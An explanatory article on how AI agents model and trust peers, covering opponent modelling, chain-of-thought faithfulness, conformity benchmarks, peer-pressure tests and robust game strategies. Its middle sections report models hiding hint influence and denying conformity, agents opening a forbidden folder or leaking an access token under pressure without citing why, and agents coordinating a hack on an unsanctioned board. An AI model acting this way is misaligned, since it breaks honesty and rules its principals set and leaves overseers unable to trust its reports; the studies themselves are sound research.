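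The main experiment consisted of 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the agent had a correct model in half of them. The peers chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with probabilities that changed randomly at every step. With most combinations of scores, the test was right in nearly 100% of steps, both when the model was correct and when it was wrong. With only ten simulated sequences, it was right about 90% of the time on average.

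The test rarely rejected a wrong model when it used the frequency score alone. Over a long period, all of these random behaviours produced each action about equally often, so a wrong model had the same overall frequencies as the right one. Adding another score solved this, although one combination needed many more observations when there were more actions.

The test was less reliable for adaptive peers, which respond to the agent's choices. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran ten interactions with such peers in each of 78 two-player games. The test generally accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. For instance, a peer might have a rule for what to do if the agent cheats. If the agent never cheats, it never sees the peer follow that rule and can't find out that its model of the rule is wrong. The test improved when the agent chose its own actions at random, which exposed more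 of the peer's rules. The improvement was greatest for peers controlled by decision trees. Accuracy remained fairly low for peers controlled by neural networks, partly because some of the networks behaved so similarly.

A model that passes the test may therefore be wrong about situations that have not come up yet. An agent can learn more by creating such situations, though doing so with a real peer may be risky or take a lot of resources.

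B's record is too short for the full procedure, but simple calculations can apply the same idea. If B had been broken throughout and right 30% of the time, the chance of 19 or more right reports in 25 would be about 3 in a million, so that model fails. If B had been sound throughout, the chance of six or more errors would be about 3%, which isn't low enough to reject the model at the 1% level. But the chance of four or more errors in five consecutive reports somewhere in the record would be below 1%, so this model fails too, even though the posterior odds favour it over the broken model by 9,900 to 1. As in the experiments, a second score shows a problem that isn't visible in the overall frequency.

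### Language models as observers of others

All these methods use explicit calculations. A language model can instead read the history of an interaction and describe in words what the other player seems to be doing. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that, in long poker sessions, only language models with a memory that lasted through the session built detailed descriptions of their opponents and used those descriptions to deceive them.

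A detailed description of an opponent can still be wrong, and with ordinary opponents nobody knows the true beliefs to check it against. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, avoided this problem by using simulated opponents, whose beliefs they could read directly. The game was repeated hide-and-seek with two actions. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same action, and the hider wins if they choose different ones. Some opponents used nested models like those in an I-POMDP, so they tried to predict the language model while it tried to predict them.

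When Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules, the action probabilities it calculated were almost perfect at 52 of 54 points. It did much worse when it had only the history of play and had to estimate how likely the opponent thought GPT-5.4 was to choose a given action. In 24 matches, its estimates were typically off by about 0.16, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have been off by about 0.11. Asking GPT-5.4 to report this estimate before predicting the opponent's next action did not clearly improve the prediction.

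Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's own estimates of its opponent's beliefs with the true ones. The model chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96%), up from 36 (67%). These decisions came from only six matches, but the large gain shows that GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct belief about its opponent than at inferring one.

Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had a similar weakness after training to predict opponents' actions. Its average squared error was 0.012 when the experimenters told it the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when they didn't. Further training that left this information out of half the examples reduced the second error by about a third, compared with training that always included it. Predictions improved for opponents that used nested models but got worse for the simplest kind of learner, which only tracked how often the other player chose each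 action.

Winning was a poor measure of how well a model understood its opponent. With two actions, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice, so a model can win while badly misjudging its opponent. Asking GPT-5.4 to name the opponent's strategy and next move before acting raised its score per 50-round match by 9 points as a hider and by 1.7 points as a seeker, though the seeker's gain could be chance.

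The study covers a single game, and other models or richer games may give different results. For now, it suggests having ordinary code track the probability of each type and pass the result to the language model. The gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because code that has to infer a peer's beliefs from its behaviour won't get them exactly right.

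## How far to rely on the reasons a peer gives

An agent can ask a peer to explain itself as well as draw inferences from its behaviour. Suppose B writes in report 26 that a machine part is sound and gives a reason: an ultrasound scan showed no echo from inside the part, and a crack would have caused one.

Suppose peer B tells an agent that a part has no crack because the scan shows no echo. The agent can treat this explanation as an argument, and check whether the scan shows no echo and whether a crack would cause one. Or it can treat the explanation as a record of how B decided, and conclude that B looked at the scan, would have reported a crack if there had been an echo, and will probably judge the next part the same way.

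If B never looked at the scan and just repeated what the part's owner had told it, its explanation may still be a good argument, but it is a false record of how B reached its conclusion. An explanation makes a peer less opaque only if it accurately describes how the peer reached its conclusion.

### Checking the argument

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave language models questions along with the answers and reasoning of several peers. One question is what stays the same when a sound passes into a denser medium. A peer called Jack chooses the wavelength and calls the evidence absolute. But Jack also states that the frequency stays constant, that the velocity changes, and that velocity equals frequency times wavelength. Together, these premises mean that the wavelength must change, so they rule out Jack's answer and support the correct one, frequency.

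The agent needs to know very little acoustics to see this, and it doesn't need to know how Jack really arrived at the answer. But it can check only the steps it understands, and an argument can mislead without containing a false step. For example, a peer that wants the machine part sold could describe the clean ultrasound scan and leave out an X-ray that shows a crack.

### What models leave out

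Reasoning models are language models that write a long working text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it mentions whatever influenced the answer. They test this by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also cites Chen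 and colleagues (2025), who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

They also describe the whole chain of thought, which other agents seldom see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the same runs and searched the thinking and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the words appeared as follows:

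| Where the hint's words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A peer that received only the answers would have seen a sign of the hint in about a third of cases. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it would have seen none in 819 answers, although the words appeared in the model's thinking 93% of the time. Models disclosed the influence most often when they followed the professor, whom they mentioned in both their thinking and their answer 58.8% of the time.

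The gap may be smaller than it looks. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking. The count also covers every answer that matched the hint, so it may include some that the model would have given anyway, with no influence to acknowledge. Young suspects that the omissions are a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, not an attempt to deceive.

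*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a harsher test. The experimenters planted a sentence in the model's thinking, such as one saying it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had taken up his name. They then checked whether the model would admit to following it. The planted reasoning affected the models' outputs, but the models would not acknowledge it.

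### What silence is worth

Suppose an agent suspects that a peer simply adopted its user's suggestion, and thinks this as likely as not. The peer's explanation doesn't mention the suggestion. If an uninfluenced peer would never mention it, the agent can use Young's figures to calculate how much the silence should reassure it:

| What the agent can read | Chance that an influenced peer mentions it | Probability of influence after silence |
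|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 50% |
| Answers from an average model | 33% | 40% |
| An average model's thinking | 88% | 11% |

With an opaque peer the agent is in one of the first two rows, so silence tells it little or nothing.

As the experimenters did, the agent can instead ask the peer the question again without the suggestion and see whether the answer changes, which is a better test. It should ask several times with the suggestion and several times without it, because a language model's answers often vary from run to run even without a suggestion. The peer must also not remember the earlier conversation.

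### Peers' reasoning in training

If an agent can check arguments, seeing its peers' reasoning should help it more than seeing only their answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two small models. Each model saw five past questions with two peers' answers, then a new question with answers from the same peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The experimenters trained the models by rewarding correct final answers. In one version the models saw only the peers' answers to the new question, and in the other they also saw the peers' reasoning.

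After training, two further tests changed the peers' behaviour. In one, the peers swapped roles on the new question, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. In the other, both were wrong. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B on the Math500 set of mathematics problems were:

| New question | Answers only | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles as before | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Roles swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
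| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

A model that relied on the peers' records would have followed the wrong peer after the swap and done very badly. With reasoning in view, this one lost only about 5 points, so it hardly used the history. (The percentages all fit a test set of 37 questions, in which case the loss is two questions. On a set of programming problems, accuracy rose slightly after the swap.)

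When both peers were wrong, seeing their reasoning helped the model a lot, presumably because it could spot some of the mistakes. But the model still did worse than a copy trained without any peers, which scored 64.9%. This was partly because one of the two peers had always been right during training, so the model had little reason to look for a third answer.

### Judging the peer before seeing its answer

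To make models use the history, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the past questions and the peers' answers to them. It writes a summary of how reliable each peer is.
2. The model sees the summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the history. It then gives its own answer.

The first stage hides the new question, so a persuasive new answer can't affect the model's assessment of the peer. The strongest version also has the model name the most reliable peer at the end of that stage and rewards correct choices during training. This raised Qwen 2.5-3B's score on Math500 from 73.0% to 81.1% with answers only, and from 86.5% to 100% with reasoning. The same extra reward without the split into stages lowered the scores to 62.2% and 75.7%. Zhou and colleagues say the model had learnt to identify the reliable peer from clues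 in the new answers instead of from the history.

One peer was always right, so the model only had to find that peer and copy it to score 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the two stages on larger models without any extra training, this time with four peers. One peer gave correct answers with genuine reasoning, and the other three gave wrong answers with small errors inserted into the reasoning. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The models saw only the peers' answers to the new question. In the last column, the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer.

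| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | Two stages | Two stages, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |

The last column shows that the models now used the peers' records, and that doing so can hurt them. On 40 harder science questions from GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0% when the trusted peer was wrong, although it scored 90.0% alone. GPT-5-mini lost much less, probably because it checked more for itself. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too much on a peer that later fails or is compromised. Peer B is an example. A summary that called B reliable after its first 20 reports would have misled the agent in four of the next five.

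The method also depends on the model's ability to judge whether its peers' past answers were right, because the history in the published example doesn't include that information. On MMLU-Pro, most models identified the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, Qwen 3-8B did so only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four peers. A track record based on outcomes that the agent has checked avoids this problem.

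The gains were smaller when the peers were four ordinary models that all tried to answer correctly. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 85.6% to 86.7% on MMLU-Pro with answers only, a difference of one question. The Gemini models gained little there or even scored lower. Zhou and colleagues suspect this was because the strong peer was itself Gemini 3 Flash, which would have shared much of their knowledge and many of their mistakes.

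Every test included one peer that was reliable or at least strong, and the history covered at most eight questions. An agent in a real group may have no good peers, but it would still name one of them if instructed to name the most trustworthy.

### Giving up a right answer

The tests where both peers were wrong are an extreme case of conformity, in which an agent abandons a correct answer because of what others have said. *Conformity in Large Language Models* reports that every model tested conformed to the majority to some degree, whether or not its first answer was correct.

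Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm to measure this. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers each question alone. It then answers after six scripted peers, which all give the same answer. There are three misleading situations:

- Wrong guidance: the peers give a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds.
- Trust: the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer.
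- Doubt: the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the correct answer.

Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right. The table shows how often each model got a question wrong that it had answered correctly alone:

| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
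| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The last column is the strangest, because the peers were right and agreed with the model's own earlier answer. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model had learnt to doubt the peers and rejected a correct answer because of who gave it. An agent that judged the argument for the answer would have had no reason to reject it. Some of the switches in every column may also be ordinary variation between runs.

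Weng and colleagues then asked two of the models to explain answers on which they had followed the others. Llama3-70B admitted to the influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B denied it in 253 of 260. Asking the models to double-check also had mixed effects. In the trust situation, it cut Llama3-70B's error rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

KAIROS, a benchmark by Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, looks more closely at what earns a peer influence. The experimenters recorded a model's own answers to 3,000 questions and then wrote a fictional history in which the peers had agreed with the model in anything from none to all of the past rounds. On the new question, a peer could repeat the model's answer or oppose it. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B ended up with the right answer:

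| Model's first answer | What the peers say | Peers never agreed before | Peers always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The most tempting wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | The least tempting wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Peers that had always agreed with the model could persuade it to abandon a right answer almost half the time, even when they offered the least plausible alternative. Song and colleagues call past agreement "trust", but it isn't the same as accuracy, because a peer also earned it by repeating the model's mistakes. As a result, the model was most easily persuaded by the peers that were least likely to correct it.

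Training improved accuracy, but the models still did worse with peers than alone. With the best training method, they averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. The 2025 paper concludes that this training made models less robust to social influence than before. But a later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that careful training can improve both robustness and accuracy.

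The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and the KAIROS ones are small. Zhou and colleagues tested larger models with four peers, three deceptive and one always right. Without any history, these models mostly scored within a few points of what they scored alone. That suggests newer models are harder to mislead about the answer to a question, though the peer that was always right may have helped.

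### Teammates who change their minds

Deciding whether to follow a rule is different from deciding which answer is correct. In October 2026 the security company Check Point described a test of how teammates affect rule-breaking. According to Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, the tested agent worked in a simulated finance team and had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with posts that the experimenters had scripted for ten teammates.

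| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Without this |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One accepted the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four accepted the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
| Eight accepted the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

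The teammates' arguments made the agent more careful, but their example made it less careful, even though in the reversals they gave no reasons and asked for nothing. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while a direct argument is easy to recognise as pressure. If so, the agent's inference wasn't absurd, because eight colleagues who accept a rule and then ignore it may know that someone has withdrawn it. But they may also be copying one another, in which case eight of them provide very little more evidence than one.

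In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the ban had been lifted. Anyone who read only the agent's log would have missed the teammate's influence, which the experimenters found by changing one thing at a time.

Check Point sells security software for AI agents. The test covered a single model, which Laurmaa doesn't name, and the experimenters adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time to begin with. The changes between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages, which don't show how often agents break rules in practice.

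Agents sometimes cite their peers' actions to justify their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. One message, which Laurmaa quotes from OpenAI's publication, read "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

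### What a direct question can reveal

A peer that doesn't volunteer what it did may still admit it when asked. The evidence comes from a test by the company AE Studio, and the only detailed account of it is a news report, Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. Coding agents built on nine models had to fix a faulty pricing service. Each had a secret access token and explicit instructions not to share it. On a forum, 24 other agents offered to help if the coding agent posted its token and ran an installation script.

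In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. A threat to replace agents that failed raised the share that ran the script from 19% to 34%. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. The providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those two have no complete score.

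| What the agent had done | Agents | Said so unprompted | Admitted it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the token | 43 | 8 | 43 |
| Run the script | 117 | 15 | 109 |

(These totals are too large for the 181 trials alone, so they must include other runs.)

Suppose an agent starts with a 24% probability that a peer ran the script, and peers never falsely claim to have run it. If the peer says nothing about it, the probability falls only to 22%, because most of the peers that ran the script said nothing either. If the agent asks and the peer denies running it, the probability falls to about 2%.

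These agents had no instructions to hide what they had done, and an agent that wanted to deceive would be less forthcoming. They were also asked about an action, which they could look up in their own logs. The logs would not have shown *why* they acted, and in the tests by Young, by Weng and colleagues and by Check Point, models left out the reasons more often than anything else.

The agent could therefore ask B whether anyone has changed its software or equipment since report 20. If someone has, B may well know and say so. But if B's sensor has come loose, B may not know, and would then honestly answer no. A deceptive B would also answer no. The scan behind report 26 is more useful because the agent can compare it with B's reasoning whatever has happened to B.

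## Acting on a model of a peer that may be wrong

An agent that has inferred a model of its peer has to decide how far to act on it. Choosing whatever is best under the model (a *best response*) can lead to heavy losses when the model is wrong, while preparing for the worst any peer could do gains little when the model is right. Much of the research on compromises between these strategies is about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because the worst case is easy to define there.

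### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round. Its model predicts that the peer will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the model is right, an agent that always plays paper earns 0.25 points a round on average, because it beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. But a peer that notices can switch to scissors and win a point every round.

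Playing the three moves equally often is the game's equilibrium strategy, and it earns 0 on average whatever the peer does.

The simplest compromise is to play paper with probability w and choose at random otherwise. The agent then earns 0.25w if the model is right and loses w at worst. It can do better by playing rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time and scissors never, which earns 1/6 if the model is right and loses 1/3 at worst. To earn the same 1/6, the first strategy has to risk losing 2/3, because its random choices include scissors, the worst move against a peer that favours rock.

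| Largest average loss allowed | Simple mixture earns | Best strategy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give a general way to find these better compromises. The agent imagines a peer that follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a modified game in which a chance event at the start decides which way the peer will play, and only the peer sees the outcome. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is the ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

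In rock-paper-scissors, the agent is looking for the strategy with the highest value of

p × (earnings if the model is right) − (1 − p) × (worst-case loss).

With p = 0.75, playing each move with equal probability scores 0, and always playing paper scores 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 1 ≈ −0.06. Playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds scores 0.75 × 1/6 − 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.04, and this is the best of all strategies for any p between 2/3 and 8/9. Below 2/3 the agent should ignore the model and play each move with equal probability, and above 8/9 it should always play paper.

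Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model. An agent can therefore decide how much to risk and adjust p until the response risks that much.

They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They built a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven poker programs, choosing p so that the restricted response could lose only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who always folds loses 750.) Then they played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium player. The table shows the winnings for four of the targets, in the same unit:

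| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best responses did well against their targets and badly against almost every other opponent. A60 was a very weak program, yet every best response built for a different opponent lost to it. The restricted responses won less against their targets than the best responses did, but they rarely lost much to the other opponents.

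However, two of the four restricted responses in the table averaged less than the near-equilibrium player, which averaged 56 without modelling anyone. The A60 response averaged 78, but almost all of that came from playing against A60. Against the other seven opponents it won only about 7, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium player. A restricted response is worth using when the agent has some reason to expect to face the peer it has modelled.

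Johanson and colleagues also tested their players against two programs they had not modelled. One player had four restricted responses and learnt during the match which to use. It won more from the two programs than the near-equilibrium player did. A player that chose among four best responses in the same way did poorly.

### When the model rests on few observations

The proof compares strategies by how well they do against the model, which may differ from the real peer. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built models of a slightly over-aggressive poker program from different numbers of observed games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the restricted response both easier to exploit and less successful against the real program. Many situations never came up in the observed games, and for those the model used a default guess that the program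 would match the current bet.

A single p expresses the same confidence in every part of the model. Johanson and Bowling replace it with a separate value for each situation, depending on how often the agent has seen the peer act there. One version uses

confidence = P × n / (n + s),

where n is the number of observations, P is the highest confidence allowed and s sets how quickly confidence grows. With P = 1 and s = 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. With no observations the confidence is 0, so the agent prepares for the worst in that situation instead of guessing.

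This largely solved the problem. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the agent gained little from its model, but it also took on little extra risk as long as P was below 1. The method handles incomplete models, but a peer that has changed since the agent observed it, as B may have done after report 20, can still mislead an agent with thousands of observations.

### A budget for risk

An agent can adjust how much it risks as it learns how well its model works, instead of setting the risk once. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) give the agent a budget for how much it can risk losing. In each round, the agent uses the strategy its model predicts will do best among those whose worst-case average loss is within the budget. It then adds the strategy's average payoff against the peer's actual move to the budget, so it can risk more after gains and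 less after losses. Using this average instead of the payoff the agent actually received reduces the effect of luck.

The agent also needs an allowance for losses to get started. In rock-paper-scissors, this allowance grows by 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, reaching about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The agent's expected total loss over those rounds can't exceed this amount, whatever the peer does.

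McCracken and Bowling added this budget to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors tournament, one program at a time. They repeated the tournament 50 times, with each program playing 1,000 rounds against every other entrant. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with the budget, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest program, Peterbot, went from −19,674 points to 101, while the strongest, Iocaine Powder, went from 4,123 to 4,116.

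The budget can limit an agent's losses when its model fails, though it doesn't improve the model. One program, RussRocker4, lost to the champion by 14 points with the budget, compared with 519 without it, and still beat Peterbot by 992. In two pairings, both against Peterbot, the budget reduced a program's winnings by about half or more.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives a stricter rule, under which an agent risks only what it has already gained from its peer's mistakes. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent following this rule can never start exploiting its peer, because playing the three moves with equal probability averages 0 against any move, so none of the peer's moves counts as a mistake. Suppose the peer also has a fourth move that loses to the other three. Each time the peer uses it, the agent earns a point from the same random play. The agent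 can then play paper for one round and still average at least 0 overall, even if the peer plays scissors.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that algorithms with this guarantee have worked on small games with hidden information. These algorithms do not scale to games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, where strong programs can compute an equilibrium only for a simplified version of the game.

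The same idea can limit the harm that B does. Suppose the agent has gained €1 from each right report and lost €1 from each wrong one, which leaves it €13 ahead after 25 reports. If it risks at most €13 on report 26, it can't end up worse off than if it had never dealt with B. Whether it should risk anything still depends on its model of B. If it stands to win or lose the amount it stakes, it gains an average of €0.80 per euro under the model in which B's type is fixed, and loses an average of €0.36 per euro under the model in which B can break down.

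### How two partners fall into retaliation

All these methods measure safety against a peer that wants the agent to lose. With a partner, both sides can gain, and an agent that treats every odd action as an attack may destroy the partnership.

The standard example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

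A well-known strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate indefinitely as long as nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the agent accidentally defects in round 2:

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two contrite tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| 2 | agent defects by accident | agent defects by accident |
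| 3 | peer retaliates | peer retaliates |
| 4 | agent retaliates | both cooperate |
| 5 | peer retaliates | both cooperate |

The tit-for-tat players now take turns to defect, and their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. If a second accident makes the player who meant to cooperate defect, both defect from then on and get 1 point a round, even though neither ever wanted to exploit the other.

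### Generosity and contrition

*Generous tit-for-tat* ends such feuds by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it forgives too often, though, defecting pays. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, and let g be the probability of forgiving. In a long game, g has to satisfy two conditions:

- A single defection must not pay. It gains T − R at once. If the peer then cooperates again, it loses R − S in the next round whenever the agent retaliates. So (1 − g)(R − S) must be at least T − R.
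- Constant defection must not pay. It earns gT + (1 − g)P a round, which must be no more than R.

The most generous value that meets both is

g = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first expression is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the agent forgives one defection in three. When two such players meet, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives.

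Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, a player who defects without cause is in bad standing until it cooperates again. A player retaliates only if it is in good standing and the other player isn't. In the table above, the agent accepts the retaliation in round 3 without answering it, and cooperation resumes in round 4. Against a constant defector, the agent defects in every round after the first, so the defector earns 1 point in each of those rounds.

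Contrition works only if the players agree about what happened. Suppose the peer cooperates, but a garbled message makes this look like a defection to the agent. The agent retaliates and believes it has good cause. The peer knows that it cooperated, so it considers the agent at fault and retaliates too. They then return to alternating retaliation. Generous tit-for-tat can also recover from this kind of error, because it forgives without knowing who was at fault.

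A peer can deliberately exploit that forgiveness. With g = 1/3, a peer that always defects earns 2.33 points a round, compared with 1 against strict tit-for-tat, and the agent's average falls from 1 to 0.67. The peer would still earn more by cooperating, which yields 3 points a round. But if it defects every second round, it also averages exactly 3, while the agent averages only 2.17. A peer that benefits from the agent's losses would prefer alternating to always cooperating.

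Forgiving one defection in four makes the pattern unprofitable, since the peer then averages 2.88. However, feuds after accidental defections last longer, with three retaliations on average instead of two. The agent can also count defections, which soon distinguishes a partner that slips in 2% of rounds from a peer that defects in half of them. This test will miss an exploiter that defects no more often than an honest partner slips, but such an exploiter also does less damage.

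### Teams that may contain a saboteur

In larger teams, the agent may not know which of its peers are partners. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Simin Li and colleagues, ICLR 2024) applies the idea of types to teams that learn by trial and error. Any teammate may be an ordinary partner or a Byzantine agent, which takes the most damaging actions it can. Each agent learns how to act given its current beliefs about the others' types, so it can cooperate with likely partners while protecting itself against likely Byzantine agents.

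Li and colleagues prove that the resulting equilibrium is at least as good as that of earlier methods. They tested their method in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and battles in the video game StarCraft II, and report that their teams kept cooperating under worst-case attacks. These agents learnt during training how to act on their beliefs, whereas an agent that receives a trust score without such training has to work out how to use it.

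### Accurate trust that doesn't change the vote

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. Five agents negotiated the terms of a project, which covered five issues with four options each. In each round, one agent proposed a complete deal and the others voted on it. A deal needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's, and the agents had 15 rounds to reach one.

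One of the five agents was a saboteur with secret instructions to prevent any agreement. Every game had at least seven possible deals that were better than no deal for all four honest agents, and they could pass a deal without the saboteur's vote. Some honest agents were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than the minimum they could accept.

The same agents played 20 games in a row. They kept no transcripts between games, only a trust score for each of the others. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores:

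- The model counted good and bad behaviour, and a program turned the counts into a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- The model filled in a fixed rubric, with measures such as how often an agent cast the deciding vote against a deal.
- The model chose its own criteria.

With two hard bargainers in the group, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria, and Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the rubric. The Beta score was never the best method but stayed above 89% for both models.

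Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement in any condition. The table shows how often Grok's groups with one hard bargainer reached a deal. In the middle column, the experimenters reused the trust scores from the first column and added instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes. In the last column, the agents had the instructions from the start and formed their own scores.

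| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores with instructions | New scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Without any trust scores, the groups agreed in 45.5% of games. The instructions helped a lot even when the scores stayed the same, so the agents had not been using some of the useful information they had.

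Sarker and colleagues also tested whether the instructions helped without accurate scores. The groups agreed in 49.0% of games when every score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5% when the scores were random. Neither result differs significantly from 45.5%, but given the result with random scores, some of the improvement may have come from the instructions themselves or from chance. The evidence was also weaker for the groups with two hard bargainers, where adding instructions to the same scores raised Grok's agreement rate by 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

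### One rejection too many

Many games failed because a deal could survive only one rejection, which usually came from the saboteur. A rejection from a single honest agent was then enough to block the deal. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's included a deal that suited every honest agent but was blocked this way.

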